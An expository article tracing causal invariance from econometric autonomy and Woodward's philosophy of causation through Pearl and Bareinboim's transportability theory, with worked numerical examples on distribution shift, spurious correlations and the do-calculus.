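# Causal invariance in machine learning: from transportability theory to invariant risk minimization, 2012–2020

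## Why predictions fail in new settings: the basic concepts

Causal invariance is the idea that the relation between a quantity and its causes stays the same when other parts of a setting change. Economists and philosophers of science had used it for decades to tell causes from correlations. Between 2012 and 2020, several groups of machine-learning researchers tried to build it into predictive models, because models that do well in one setting often fail in another.

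The field usually illustrates this failure with an image classifier that does not recognize a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows in different places. The tagger labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99 percent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts. A neural network can then do very well in training by treating green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it fails on a cow standing on sand.

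Beery and her co-authors measured how much a classifier's error rises in new locations. They used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so the background at each location hardly changes. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new locations. Error was 19 percent at the old locations and 41 percent at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so differences in how common each animal was probably don't explain the rise. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8 and 20 percent. Error still more than doubled at the new locations with most of the background removed, which suggests that the background was only part of the problem. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

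Larger models still have this problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on images with a misleading object or background, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 51 percent, compared with 82 percent on ordinary questions. The researchers built the test from another model's mistakes, so the gap shows that the weakness exists but not how often it matters in ordinary use. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists associations between objects and backgrounds as an important source of such models' failures. High accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on these associations. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a model that correctly names a water ouzel, a river bird, perhaps because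 of the water around it.

### Environments and ordinary training

An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital, a country or an experiment, that supplies data with its own probability distribution. Many machine-learning papers call it a *domain*. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives as examples records from ten countries and economic data divided into blocks of time. The data cover only the observed environments, but the predictor has to work in a much larger set that includes every other country and every future period.

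Ordinary training ignores the boundaries between environments. In *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, one pools all the training examples and picks the prediction rule f with the smallest average error on them,

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the input of example i, yᵢ its label and n the number of examples. Training one cow detector on the merged photographs of two countries is ERM.

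*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) argues that merging training data from different environments discards information about which correlations vary between them. Suppose 80 percent of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90 percent of those from another do. The correlation between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but because it varies, it may well fail in a third. The correlation between cows and their shape does not vary. If we shuffle the pictures together, both correlations look strong and nothing in the data distinguishes them. A *spurious correlation* is a correlation between input and label that holds in training but need not hold in a new environment.

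### Kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution the training data came from and the one the model encounters in use. A typical case is a model trained at one hospital and used at another with different scanners and patients. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts into three kinds, according to whether the change is in the distribution of the inputs, p(x), the distribution of the label, p(y), or the distribution of the label given the inputs, p(y | x).

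Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of predicting how a cell will splice a genomic sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery is plausibly the same. Covariate shift can still make predictions worse, because training on limited data tends to find a simple rule that fits well where the training inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

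In *label shift*, the reverse case, p(y) changes but the distribution of the inputs given the label, p(x | y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5 percent. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. This changes the probability that a patient with a given symptom has pneumonia. Suppose that 90 percent of pneumonia patients cough, and 10 percent of everyone else. When 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, fewer than 1 in 100 of those who cough have it. When 5 percent do, the figure is about 1 in 3. A model that still used the August probabilities in January would greatly underestimate the risk for patients who cough.

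The two assumptions rarely hold together. They can when the input leaves no doubt about the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Schölkopf's group argued that which assumption to expect depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

The survey's remaining kind, *concept shift*, is a change in p(y | x). The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. People who see the whole picture call the animal a cow on either grass or sand, so if the input is the full image, the move to the beach is close to covariate shift. If the input is only the color of the ground, the probability that the animal is a cow changes a great deal, so a model that relies on the ground faces a severe shift instead of a fairly mild one.

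The ways to correct for a shift depend on the available data. In *domain adaptation*, the learner has some data from the target environment, with or without labels. For example, a hospital may have collected its own X-rays but no diagnoses. In the pneumonia case, unlabeled data are enough to estimate the new share of patients with the disease if we assume label shift. Suppose the detector catches 60 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 0.04 percent of healthy patients. Under label shift, these rates still hold in January, when the detector flags 5 percent of all patients. If q is the true share of patients with pneumonia, then 0.05 = 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q), so q is about 8.3 percent. Lipton and his co-authors solve the same equation for any number of classes, then retrain the model with each class weighted by its new frequency. The estimate would be wrong if pneumonia had started to look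 different on the X-rays.

In *domain generalization*, the learner has data from several training environments but none from the target environment, as when a self-driving car trained only in clear weather has to drive in a snowstorm. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains that one therefore has to assume that something stays the same between the training environments and the new one, and that methods differ in what they assume. Causal invariance is one such assumption.

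### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes, called its *parents*, and a noise term that stands for everything else. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's *mechanism* is its equation, or the conditional distribution that equation implies.

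Unlike regressions, these equations have a direction. An *intervention* replaces one or more of them and leaves the rest unchanged. Schölkopf and his colleagues illustrate the difference with storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. This correlation makes storks useful for predicting births. Breeding more storks would replace the equation for storks but would not change the birth rate, because storks do not appear in the equation for births.

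In these terms, we can treat environments as versions of a single causal model, each produced by a different intervention. Bühlmann requires that the environment neither act directly on the label nor alter the mechanism that leads from the inputs to the label. If both conditions hold, the distribution of the label given its direct causes is the same in every environment, because it depends only on the label's own equation and noise. The proof takes one line, but meeting the conditions and measuring the direct causes are difficult. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, note that one can rarely claim to have recorded every cause of the target, and that an unrecorded cause that varies between environments can spoil the predictions.

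### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and his co-authors give a small example in which every cause is on record and every number is easy to check. It has three variables:

X1 = noise with variance s

Y = X1 + noise with variance s

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and have mean zero. X1 causes Y, which causes X2. For example, X1 could be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of an illness, and X2 a symptom. The task is to predict Y. The two training environments differ only in s, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

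There are three ways to regress Y on the inputs by least squares:

| Inputs | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Squared error | Error at s = 10 | Error at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | none | s | 10 | 20 |
| X2 only | none | 2s/(2s + 1) | 2s/(2s + 1) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The weights in the last row depend on how precisely each input indicates Y. Given X1, Y has variance s, while X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. Least squares weights the inputs in inverse proportion to these variances, so the more noise there is in Y's own equation, the more weight the regression puts on X2, the symptom. At s = 10 the weights are 1/11 on X1 and 10/11 on X2, and at s = 20 they are 1/21 and 20/21.

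Only the regression on X1 keeps the same weight when s changes. Its error still rises from 10 to 20, because Y becomes harder to predict from its cause. In both regressions that use the symptom, the weights drift with s, a warning sign that pooling the data removes. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives one pair of weights, 1/16 and 15/16, with no indication that the weights differ between them.

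Now change the mechanism of X2 so that the symptom falls as the illness gets worse: X2 = −Y + noise. A drug that suppresses the symptom most in the sickest patients might do this. Take the regression on both inputs as fitted at s = 10. It predicts (X1 + 10·X2)/11. Substituting the new equation for X2, its error comes to

(20 × noise in X1 + 21 × noise in Y − 10 × noise in X2)/11,

and the average square of that is (400·10 + 441·10 + 100·1)/121 = 8510/121, or about 70. Before the change it was 0.91. Someone who ignored the data and always guessed zero would have an error of 20. The regression on X1 alone stays at 10, since neither X1 nor the equation for Y has changed.

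The causal rule can predict better than the rule with weights 1/11 and 10/11 even if the symptom's mechanism stays the same. If s drops close to zero, X1 predicts Y almost perfectly, but the weighted rule still adds the symptom's noise to its prediction. Its error is then about 0.83, while the error from using X1 alone is close to zero.

### What stability costs

The regression on both inputs can have arbitrarily large error. One environment that Arjovsky and colleagues allow sets X2 to a million regardless of Y, so any rule that gives X2 some weight makes an enormous error, which grows as the fixed value increases. A rule that ignores X2 but gives X1 a weight other than 1 fails in the same way when X1 is set to a huge value. The only linear rule whose worst-case error stays finite therefore gives X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of 0. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues,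 2018) states the general result that, in linear models, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily strong.

In the training distribution, the causal coefficients can never predict better than least squares, and they may do much worse. In the example, as long as the distribution doesn't change, their error is 10, compared with 0.91 for least squares.

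Whether that is worth paying depends on the size of the change. Let the symptom follow X2 = k·Y + noise, with s still at 10. Training took place at k = 1, and k = −1 is the reversal:

| Link k from Y to X2 | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 0 | 19.1 | 10 |
| −1 | 70.3 | 10 |

The two rules perform equally well when k is about 0.31. The "spurious" predictor is still clearly better when the link between illness and symptom has lost half its strength, and the causal one becomes better only when the link has lost more than two thirds. Nastl and Hardt ran similar synthetic experiments in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) and likewise found that causal features did best only after a strong shift. In a simulation by Machlanski's group, a model with all the features won when the non-causal ones kept their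 relation to the target, and lost when that relation changed sign.

Rothenhäusler and his colleagues think that shifts in practice are seldom arbitrarily large, so protecting against arbitrarily large ones is usually too cautious. Their method, anchor regression, has a parameter that moves the solution from ordinary least squares towards the causal solution as the user guards against stronger shifts. Whether to use only causes also depends on which relationships are likely to change. Many symptoms, for example, are stable from one hospital to the next, but a diagnostic model restricted to causes could not use them because they are effects of the disease.

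## Invariance as the mark of a cause in economics and philosophy, 1938–2003

Econometricians had to ask which relationships survive a change long before machine learning researchers did, because governments wanted to use past data to judge untried policies. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch used the word *autonomy* for a relationship's ability to survive changes elsewhere in the economy. He introduced it in a memorandum for a July 1938 conference in Cambridge, England, where economists discussed Jan Tinbergen's statistical work for the League of Nations.

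Frisch's student and assistant, Trygve Haavelmo, worked the idea out in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*, trace that work to Haavelmo's wish to learn how to test economic laws against data. Many economists regard Haavelmo's work as the founding document of modern econometrics, though Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo’s Econometric Thought*, notes that they have read it in very different ways.

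### Autonomy

Haavelmo explained autonomy with a car. If we drive it on a flat, dry road and record its top speed at each position of the gas pedal, we may get a very accurate rule for driving at any speed we choose. But the rule would not help us understand how the car works, and it could fail as soon as some part of the car changed. It has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relationships also hold, some of them temporary. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens to the others.

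He also defined autonomy more exactly. A relationship holds in some of the structures that the economy could plausibly have, and the larger this subset is compared with the whole set, the more autonomous the relationship. We can rely on a combination of two relationships only where both hold, so it is usually less autonomous than either. Haavelmo called such combinations *confluent*.

A confluent relationship can even have the opposite sign to a policy's effect. In one of Haavelmo's examples, prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and raising the interest rate holds prices down by reducing this excess lending. Suppose that for some years the banks keep raising the rate while lending exceeds saving and keep lowering it while lending falls short. In the data from those years, prices and interest rates rise and fall together. This correlation depends on the banks' rule for setting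 the rate and may disappear if the rule changes. Anyone who mistook it for the effect of the interest rate would try to raise prices by raising the rate, when they should lower it.

The data from those years can't show which relationship to trust, because both fit. Haavelmo concluded that no formal method could either. He called finding autonomous relationships "an art" that took intuition and factual knowledge. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relationship may hold for decades only because nothing has happened to disturb it, so a long record of stability is weak evidence of autonomy unless other conditions changed during that time.

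### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas used similar reasoning to criticize the large statistical models that economists were using to compare policies. The equations in these models described decisions such as how much households spend and how much firms invest. People base such decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, which in turn changes the equations that economists would use to predict its effects. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

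Even equations that matched people's behavior exactly before a policy change would be wrong after it, so better estimates would not solve the problem. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but he denied that this was any evidence that they could be used to compare policies.

One of his examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Economists had estimated its effect on investment as if firms expected every change in the credit to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions will switch it on and off, and a firm that expects it to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Let p be the probability that a credit now in force will still be there next year, and q the probability that a credit now absent will be back. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment that firms want by an amount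 proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d),

where r is the cost of capital and d the rate at which equipment wears out. Lucas used 0.14 and 0.15 for these. If the credit almost never comes but stays for good once it does (q = 0, p = 1), the expression equals r + d, or 0.29. If it is usually absent for five years and then in force for one (q = 1/5, p = 0), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because his model lets firms adjust fully within a year. Still, the standard method could be wrong by a factor of several, however well it had fitted past investment.

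In Haavelmo's terms, the investment equation is confluent because it combines the firms' technology and aims, which a tax reform does not change, with their expectations about taxes, which it does. Lucas proposed estimating how behavior depends on the policy rule itself, but he thought this could work only for rules that the public knows and understands. John Aldrich later traced the history of the concept in econometrics in his article "Autonomy" (1989).

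### Woodward's account of causes

Philosophers came to invariance through the study of explanation. On a traditional view, to explain something is to deduce it from a law of nature, but the scarcity of plausible laws in the social sciences makes this difficult. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, proposed instead that a generalization explains something if we can use it to work out what would have happened under other conditions. His book *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the full account.

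Some "what if" questions have misleading answers. Barometers fall before storms, so we would not have expected a storm if the barometer had not fallen, but holding the needle in place would not prevent one. Woodward therefore considers only changes produced by an *intervention*. When we ask whether X affects Y, an intervention on X is a process that fully accounts for the change in X, affects Y only through X if at all, and is not correlated with the other causes of Y. A coin toss that decides which patients get a drug comes close to this. A doctor who gives the drug to the fittest patients does not intervene in Woodward's sense, because fitness also affects recovery. Natural processes can also be interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contrasts this approach with older theories that tied causation to human action.

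For Woodward, a generalization is *invariant* if it correctly predicts how Y responds to at least some interventions on X. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails this test, even if it holds in any weather, because putting a penny in my pocket does not turn it into a dime. An equation that predicts a plant's height from water and fertilizer passes if some extra water makes the plant grow by the predicted amount. The equation would be useless for a plant heated to 1,000 degrees, but Woodward does not count that against it, since Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down at distances so small that quantum effects matter. Both hold only within a limited range of changes, and the range is much wider for Coulomb's law.

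Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and Woodward argues that relationships that hold under a wider range of interventions give deeper explanations. He offers no general way to measure this range, but we can rank two relationships if one holds under every intervention that the other does, and under some others too.

Woodward's account seems circular because it defines an intervention in terms of causes. He concedes that it cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but it can still be used to test causal claims. To know that the coin toss is an intervention, we need to know about the toss and about other causes of recovery, not whether the drug works. This answers the charge of circularity well, but it means that causal conclusions require causal assumptions as well as correlations. Bühlmann's requirement that the environment not act directly on the label is one such assumption,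 and it has to come largely from knowledge of how the environments arose.

### Modularity and Cartwright's objection

*Modularity* is the assumption that each mechanism in a system can change without the others changing. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, built it into the structural causal models of his book *Causality* (2000), in which an intervention replaces some equations and leaves the rest unchanged. His do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions, relies on modularity.

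Woodward uses modularity to choose between models that fit the same data. Suppose that A and B affect each other and that each also has an outside cause, P or Q. With the noise left out, and numbers chosen for illustration, the mechanisms are

A = P + 0.5·B

B = Q + 0.5·A

Solving the two equations for A and B gives

A = 1.33·P + 0.67·Q

B = 0.67·P + 1.33·Q

With suitable noise terms, both pairs fit the data equally well. Cutting the influence of B on A changes only one coefficient in the original pair, from 0.5 to 0. In the solved pair, all four coefficients change, and the equations become A = P and B = 0.5·P + Q. If the original pair describes the real mechanisms, nobody can change the coefficients of the solved pair one at a time. Woodward argues that at most one of the models that fit the same data can be modular in this way, so modularity identifies the causal one. Haavelmo made much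 the same point about solved systems of equations in 1944.

Cartwright objects in *Modularity* that causal systems need not be modular and generally are not. One of her examples elsewhere is a car's carburetor, which mixes air and fuel. The shape of a single chamber determines several of the causal relationships inside it, and engineers design it that way to save space and material. These relationships are causal even though engineers can't alter one without altering others.

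Woodward had already allowed that changing one mechanism alone might be impossible in practice, and required only that we can make sense of such a change. A defender of modularity can also add the chamber's shape to the model as a variable, so that a new shape counts as a new value rather than a broken mechanism. These replies preserve modularity as a requirement on models. They are less helpful to someone who has fitted equations to one carburetor and must predict how a redesigned one will behave, because several of the equations will fail at once. Prediction in a new setting depends on which mechanisms actually stay the same, even if we can imagine changing each one separately.

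The dispute soon extended to the *causal Markov condition*, which methods that learn causal graphs from data usually assume. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that anyone who gives up the condition must also give up the view that causes are a means of manipulating their effects. Their argument assumed modularity. Cartwright replied that the proof was invalid and that this premise concerned how to test causal claims, not whether causes allow manipulation.

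In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) granted that she had exposed gaps in their argument, and they restated it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) found the argument still invalid and its conclusion weaker than the causal Markov condition, which it was meant to support. Reformulating modularity would repair the proof, but would probably add little to our reasons for believing the condition. Modularity is easier to defend as a working assumption about particular systems than as part of what causation means.

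### Causes imply invariance, but does invariance reveal causes?

The claim that causes imply invariance is the older one, and Bühlmann traces it to work that Haavelmo published in 1943. Even this claim needs some care about what stays the same. At a meeting of econometricians recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo remarked that the link between past and future may be a parameter of the system and not the expected value of y given x. An unrecorded common cause shows the difference. Let H have variance 1, and let

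X = H + noise with variance v

Y = X + H

The causal effect of X on Y is invariant, since raising X by one unit always raises Y by one unit. But a predictor would learn the regression of Y on X, which also picks up the influence of H. Its slope is 1 + 1/(1 + v), so it changes with v, from 1.5 when v is 1 to 1.25 when v is 3.

The converse, that invariance reveals causes, is false without further assumptions. Suppose storms occur on 70 percent of days with low air pressure and on 10 percent of other days. Pressure is low on 20 percent of days in one town and on 60 percent in another. If both towns have perfect barometers, a low reading means a 70 percent chance of a storm in either place. The relationship between readings and storms is invariant, though the barometer does not cause storms. If people set the needle to "low" on random days, storms would occur on 22 percent of those days in the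 first town and on 46 percent in the second.

A barometer that is wrong on a tenth of days would not pass as a cause, because a low reading would mean a 52 percent chance of a storm in the first town and a 66 percent chance in the second. The perfect barometer passes only because its needle never moves separately from the pressure.

Effects can be mistaken for causes in the same way. In the earlier example of pollutant, illness and symptom, the weight on the symptom changed between environments because the noise in the illness did. If exposure to the pollutant had been the only thing that varied, the regression on both inputs would have kept its weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in every environment. The symptom would have seemed as reliable a predictor as the pollutant until a drug changed how the symptom responded to the illness.

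Kevin Hoover's "The Logic of Causal Inference" (1990) showed how an economist could still learn the direction of causation from what stays stable. The table below uses money and prices, a pair that Hoover also studied. In this example, money causes prices. Prices equal money plus noise, and money and the noise each start with a variance of 1. A monetary reform then raises the variance of money to 4. In a separate episode, a change in the goods market raises the variance of the noise in prices to 3.

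| | Before | Monetary reform | Change in the goods market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of money | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Prices regressed on money: weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prices regressed on money: squared error | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of prices | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Money regressed on prices: weight | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Money regressed on prices: squared error | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The monetary reform leaves the regression of prices on money intact, and the change in the goods market leaves the distribution of money intact. The regression of money on prices and the distribution of prices change in both cases. If prices caused money, the pattern would be reversed. The method works only if the economist knows from other sources, such as the history of the central bank, which episode affected money and which affected prices.

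Hoover had already considered the step from invariance to causes in 1990, so Bühlmann's claim that nobody did so until Peters and colleagues made it a statistical procedure in 2016 is too strong. Cartwright, in *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), also used explicit definitions of intervention, invariance and causal correctness to prove versions of two claims, that correct causal claims are invariant and that invariant claims are causally correct. Kawalec, in *Cartwright’s Approach to Invariance under Intervention* (2013), argues that correct causal claims can fail to be invariant if we define interventions more narrowly, and that the proof from invariance to causes depends heavily on modeling assumptions. For someone with data from a few environments, the most demanding assumption is that the changes between them were varied enough to break every relationship that is not causal.

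## Transportability theory, 2011–2016

Hoover used what stayed stable to infer which mechanisms were causal. Judea Pearl and his doctoral student Elias Bareinboim instead assumed that a researcher already knows which mechanisms two populations share, and asked what the researcher can infer about one population from an experiment in the other. They called this problem *transportability* in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011).

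Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment. Doctors in New York want to know the effect there, but they can only observe their patients. Comparing treated and untreated patients in their records could give the wrong answer, because people who choose the treatment may differ from people who don't. The trial avoids that problem, but its subjects were younger on average than the New York patients, so the effect in New York may be different.

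Statisticians and social scientists had long discussed such cases under the name *external validity*, mostly by listing what could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, suggest that researchers did this because warning of threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites attacks on it. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to state the assumptions that would justify applying a result in a new setting.

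### Selection diagrams

A *selection diagram* is the causal graph that the two populations share, with added markers, usually drawn as squares. A marker pointing at a variable means that the variable's mechanism (its equation or noise distribution) may differ between the populations.

The substantive assumption is that any variable without a marker has the same mechanism in both places. In the diagram for the trial, age affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and only age has a marker. The researcher is therefore assuming that the treatment has the same effect on a 70-year-old in New York as on one in Los Angeles. Adding markers makes the diagram less likely to be wrong but also less useful. If every variable has a marker, the trial contributes nothing, and the doctors have only their own records.

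A marker on the treatment alone does not prevent transporting the treatment's effect from one city to the other. It means that people in the two cities take the treatment for different reasons, and randomization removes the influence of those reasons on who is treated.

### The do-calculus

Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y when someone sets X to x, and P(y | x) for its probability when we see that X is x. For example, a storm is more likely when we see a low barometer reading than when someone sets the needle to "low".

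The *do-calculus* consists of three rules for rewriting such expressions. Each rule applies only if certain variables *separate* two others in the causal graph by blocking every path between those two. A path is any chain of arrows, whatever their directions. Knowing the value of a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. In that case, the path is blocked until we learn the value of the variable or one of its effects. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we learn that at least one came up tails, the result of the first changes the odds for the second.

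Rule 1 drops an irrelevant observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z.

Rule 3 drops an action that has no effect:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

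if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and into Z. (If a variable in Z is a direct or indirect cause of something in W, the arrows into that variable stay.)

The barometer illustrates all three rules. Once we know the air pressure, the reading adds nothing to a storm forecast (rule 1). If nothing affects both pressure and storms, a storm is as likely when we set the pressure to a given value as when we observe that value (rule 2). Moving the needle doesn't change the probability of a storm (rule 3).

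To apply the rules to two populations, we treat the markers as a variable S that takes the value s* in the target population. We write distributions in the target as P*, so the effect in New York is P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*). The effect is transportable if the rules can turn this expression into one where no term contains both a do and an s*. We can then estimate the terms with a do from the Los Angeles trial and the terms with an s* from observations in New York.

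### The simplest transport formula

Let Z be age. The derivation, which Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) set out in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, takes four steps:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Each sum runs over the values z. The first line splits the population by age. The second uses rule 1, because once we know the treatment and the age, the city makes no difference to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables with this property *S-admissible*. The third line uses rule 3, because the treatment does not change anyone's age. In the last line, the age distribution given s* is the age distribution in New York.

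Suppose the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.10 in the young and by 0.30 in the old. Half the people in Los Angeles are old, so the average effect there is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. If 80 percent of people in New York are old, the average effect there is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26.

Demographers have made this kind of adjustment, which they call *standardization*, for about a century. The theory added a way to tell when the adjustment is valid.

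### When a different formula is correct

Suppose neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which improves with age and affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. In Los Angeles, 80 percent of the old and 20 percent of the young are highly skilled, so half the population is. In New York, 65 percent are. Reweighting the results by skill instead of age would give the wrong effect for New York. The average effect in Los Angeles is 0.26 among the highly skilled, most of whom are old, and 0.14 among the rest, so reweighting by skill gives 0.65 × 0.26 + 0.35 × 0.14, or about 0.22.

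The correct answer depends on why New Yorkers are more skilled. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers learn sooner, the marker points at skill. The effect is still 0.20, and no adjustment is needed: P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)). If skill depends on age in the same way in both cities and New Yorkers are older, 75 percent of them must be old, and the effect is 0.25. Reweighting by skill is wrong in both cases, because highly skilled people differ in their mix of ages between the two cities.

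The formula changes again when Z lies between the treatment and the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a drug that prevents heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. After a trial shows this, other manufacturers start selling products that lower cholesterol, so the drug no longer changes cholesterol as it did in the trial. The marker now points at cholesterol, and the formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

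The weights are the shares of people at each cholesterol level among those in the target population who take the drug. Suppose that in the trial, 60 percent of treated patients whose cholesterol fell stayed healthy, compared with 20 percent of the other treated patients. If cholesterol falls in 40 percent of those in the target population who now take the drug, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36 percent of the population would stay healthy if everyone took it. The age formula would instead use the share of the whole population whose cholesterol fell. If that share were 25 percent, the estimate would be 30 percent.

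This formula uses rule 2 to replace P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z | x), which assumes that no unrecorded factor, such as diet, affects both cholesterol and the decision to take the drug. If one does, a second trial that measures only cholesterol would be enough, and it would be much quicker than one that waits for heart disease.

### When transport is impossible

The smallest diagram in which a causal effect cannot be transported has two recorded variables, X and Y. X causes Y, an unrecorded factor affects both, and a marker pointing at Y indicates that its mechanism may differ between the source and the target. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) proved that transport is impossible in this case by constructing two models that produce the same available data but different effects in the target.

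We can put their models in medical terms. Half the people in each city have a hidden trait. Everyone with the trait chooses the treatment, and no one else does. In Los Angeles, a patient suffers a complication only if the treatment decision doesn't match the trait. The two models differ only in New York, where patients suffer the complication only if the decision matches the trait in model 1, and everyone suffers it in model 2.

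| Share of people with the complication | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, people choose for themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Los Angeles, randomized trial | 50% | 50% |
| New York, people choose for themselves | 100% | 100% |
| New York, everyone treated | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows contain everything researchers can measure, and they are identical. No calculation can produce both 50 and 100 percent from the same inputs, so more data of the same kind would not help.

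The problem arises only when both the hidden trait and the marker on the outcome are present. Without the trait, P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x), so the doctors could estimate the effect from their own records. Without the marker, they could use the trial's result unchanged.

### Completeness and several sources

The 2011 paper did not explain how to find the right sequence of rules, and its step-by-step procedure missed some transportable effects. In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl published an algorithm that misses none. It splits the diagram into groups of variables that share unrecorded causes, which breaks the effect into one factor per group. It then checks whether we can copy each factor from the source experiments or compute it from observations of the target. If neither works for some factor, the diagram contains an *s-hedge*, a generalization of the two-variable pattern above.

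Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram has no s-hedge, and that the three rules of the do-calculus suffice to derive every valid formula. When the algorithm fails, no other method can succeed from the same diagram and data. These results assume nothing about the form of the equations, so a researcher who can rule out certain interactions between causes may be able to transport more effects. Later work on partial transportability computes a range for the effect when its exact value cannot be determined.

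The formulas also show which measurements a study can skip. Suppose that a treatment changes W, W changes Z, and Z changes the outcome, and that only the mechanism of Z differs between the cities. The formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) Σ P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w),

where the outer sum runs over z and the inner one over w. The New York researchers need to study only how Z depends on W. They don't have to record treatments or outcomes at all.

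Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) extended the theory to several source populations in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*. In their simplest example, a drug X affects a biomarker Z, which affects survival Y. Source A shares the target's mechanism for the biomarker but not for survival, and source B shares the mechanism for survival but not for the biomarker. Unrecorded common causes prevent us from computing the effect from the target's own records. Neither source is enough by itself, but together they give

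P*(y | do(x)) = Σ Pᴬ(z | do(x)) Pᴮ(y | do(z)).

Suppose that in source A the drug raises the share of patients with the biomarker from 20 to 70 percent, but the biomarker has no effect on survival there. In source B the drug doesn't change the biomarker, but the biomarker raises survival from 20 to 60 percent. The drug would have no effect on survival in a trial in either source, so averaging the two trials would also give zero. But in the target, the drug raises survival by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

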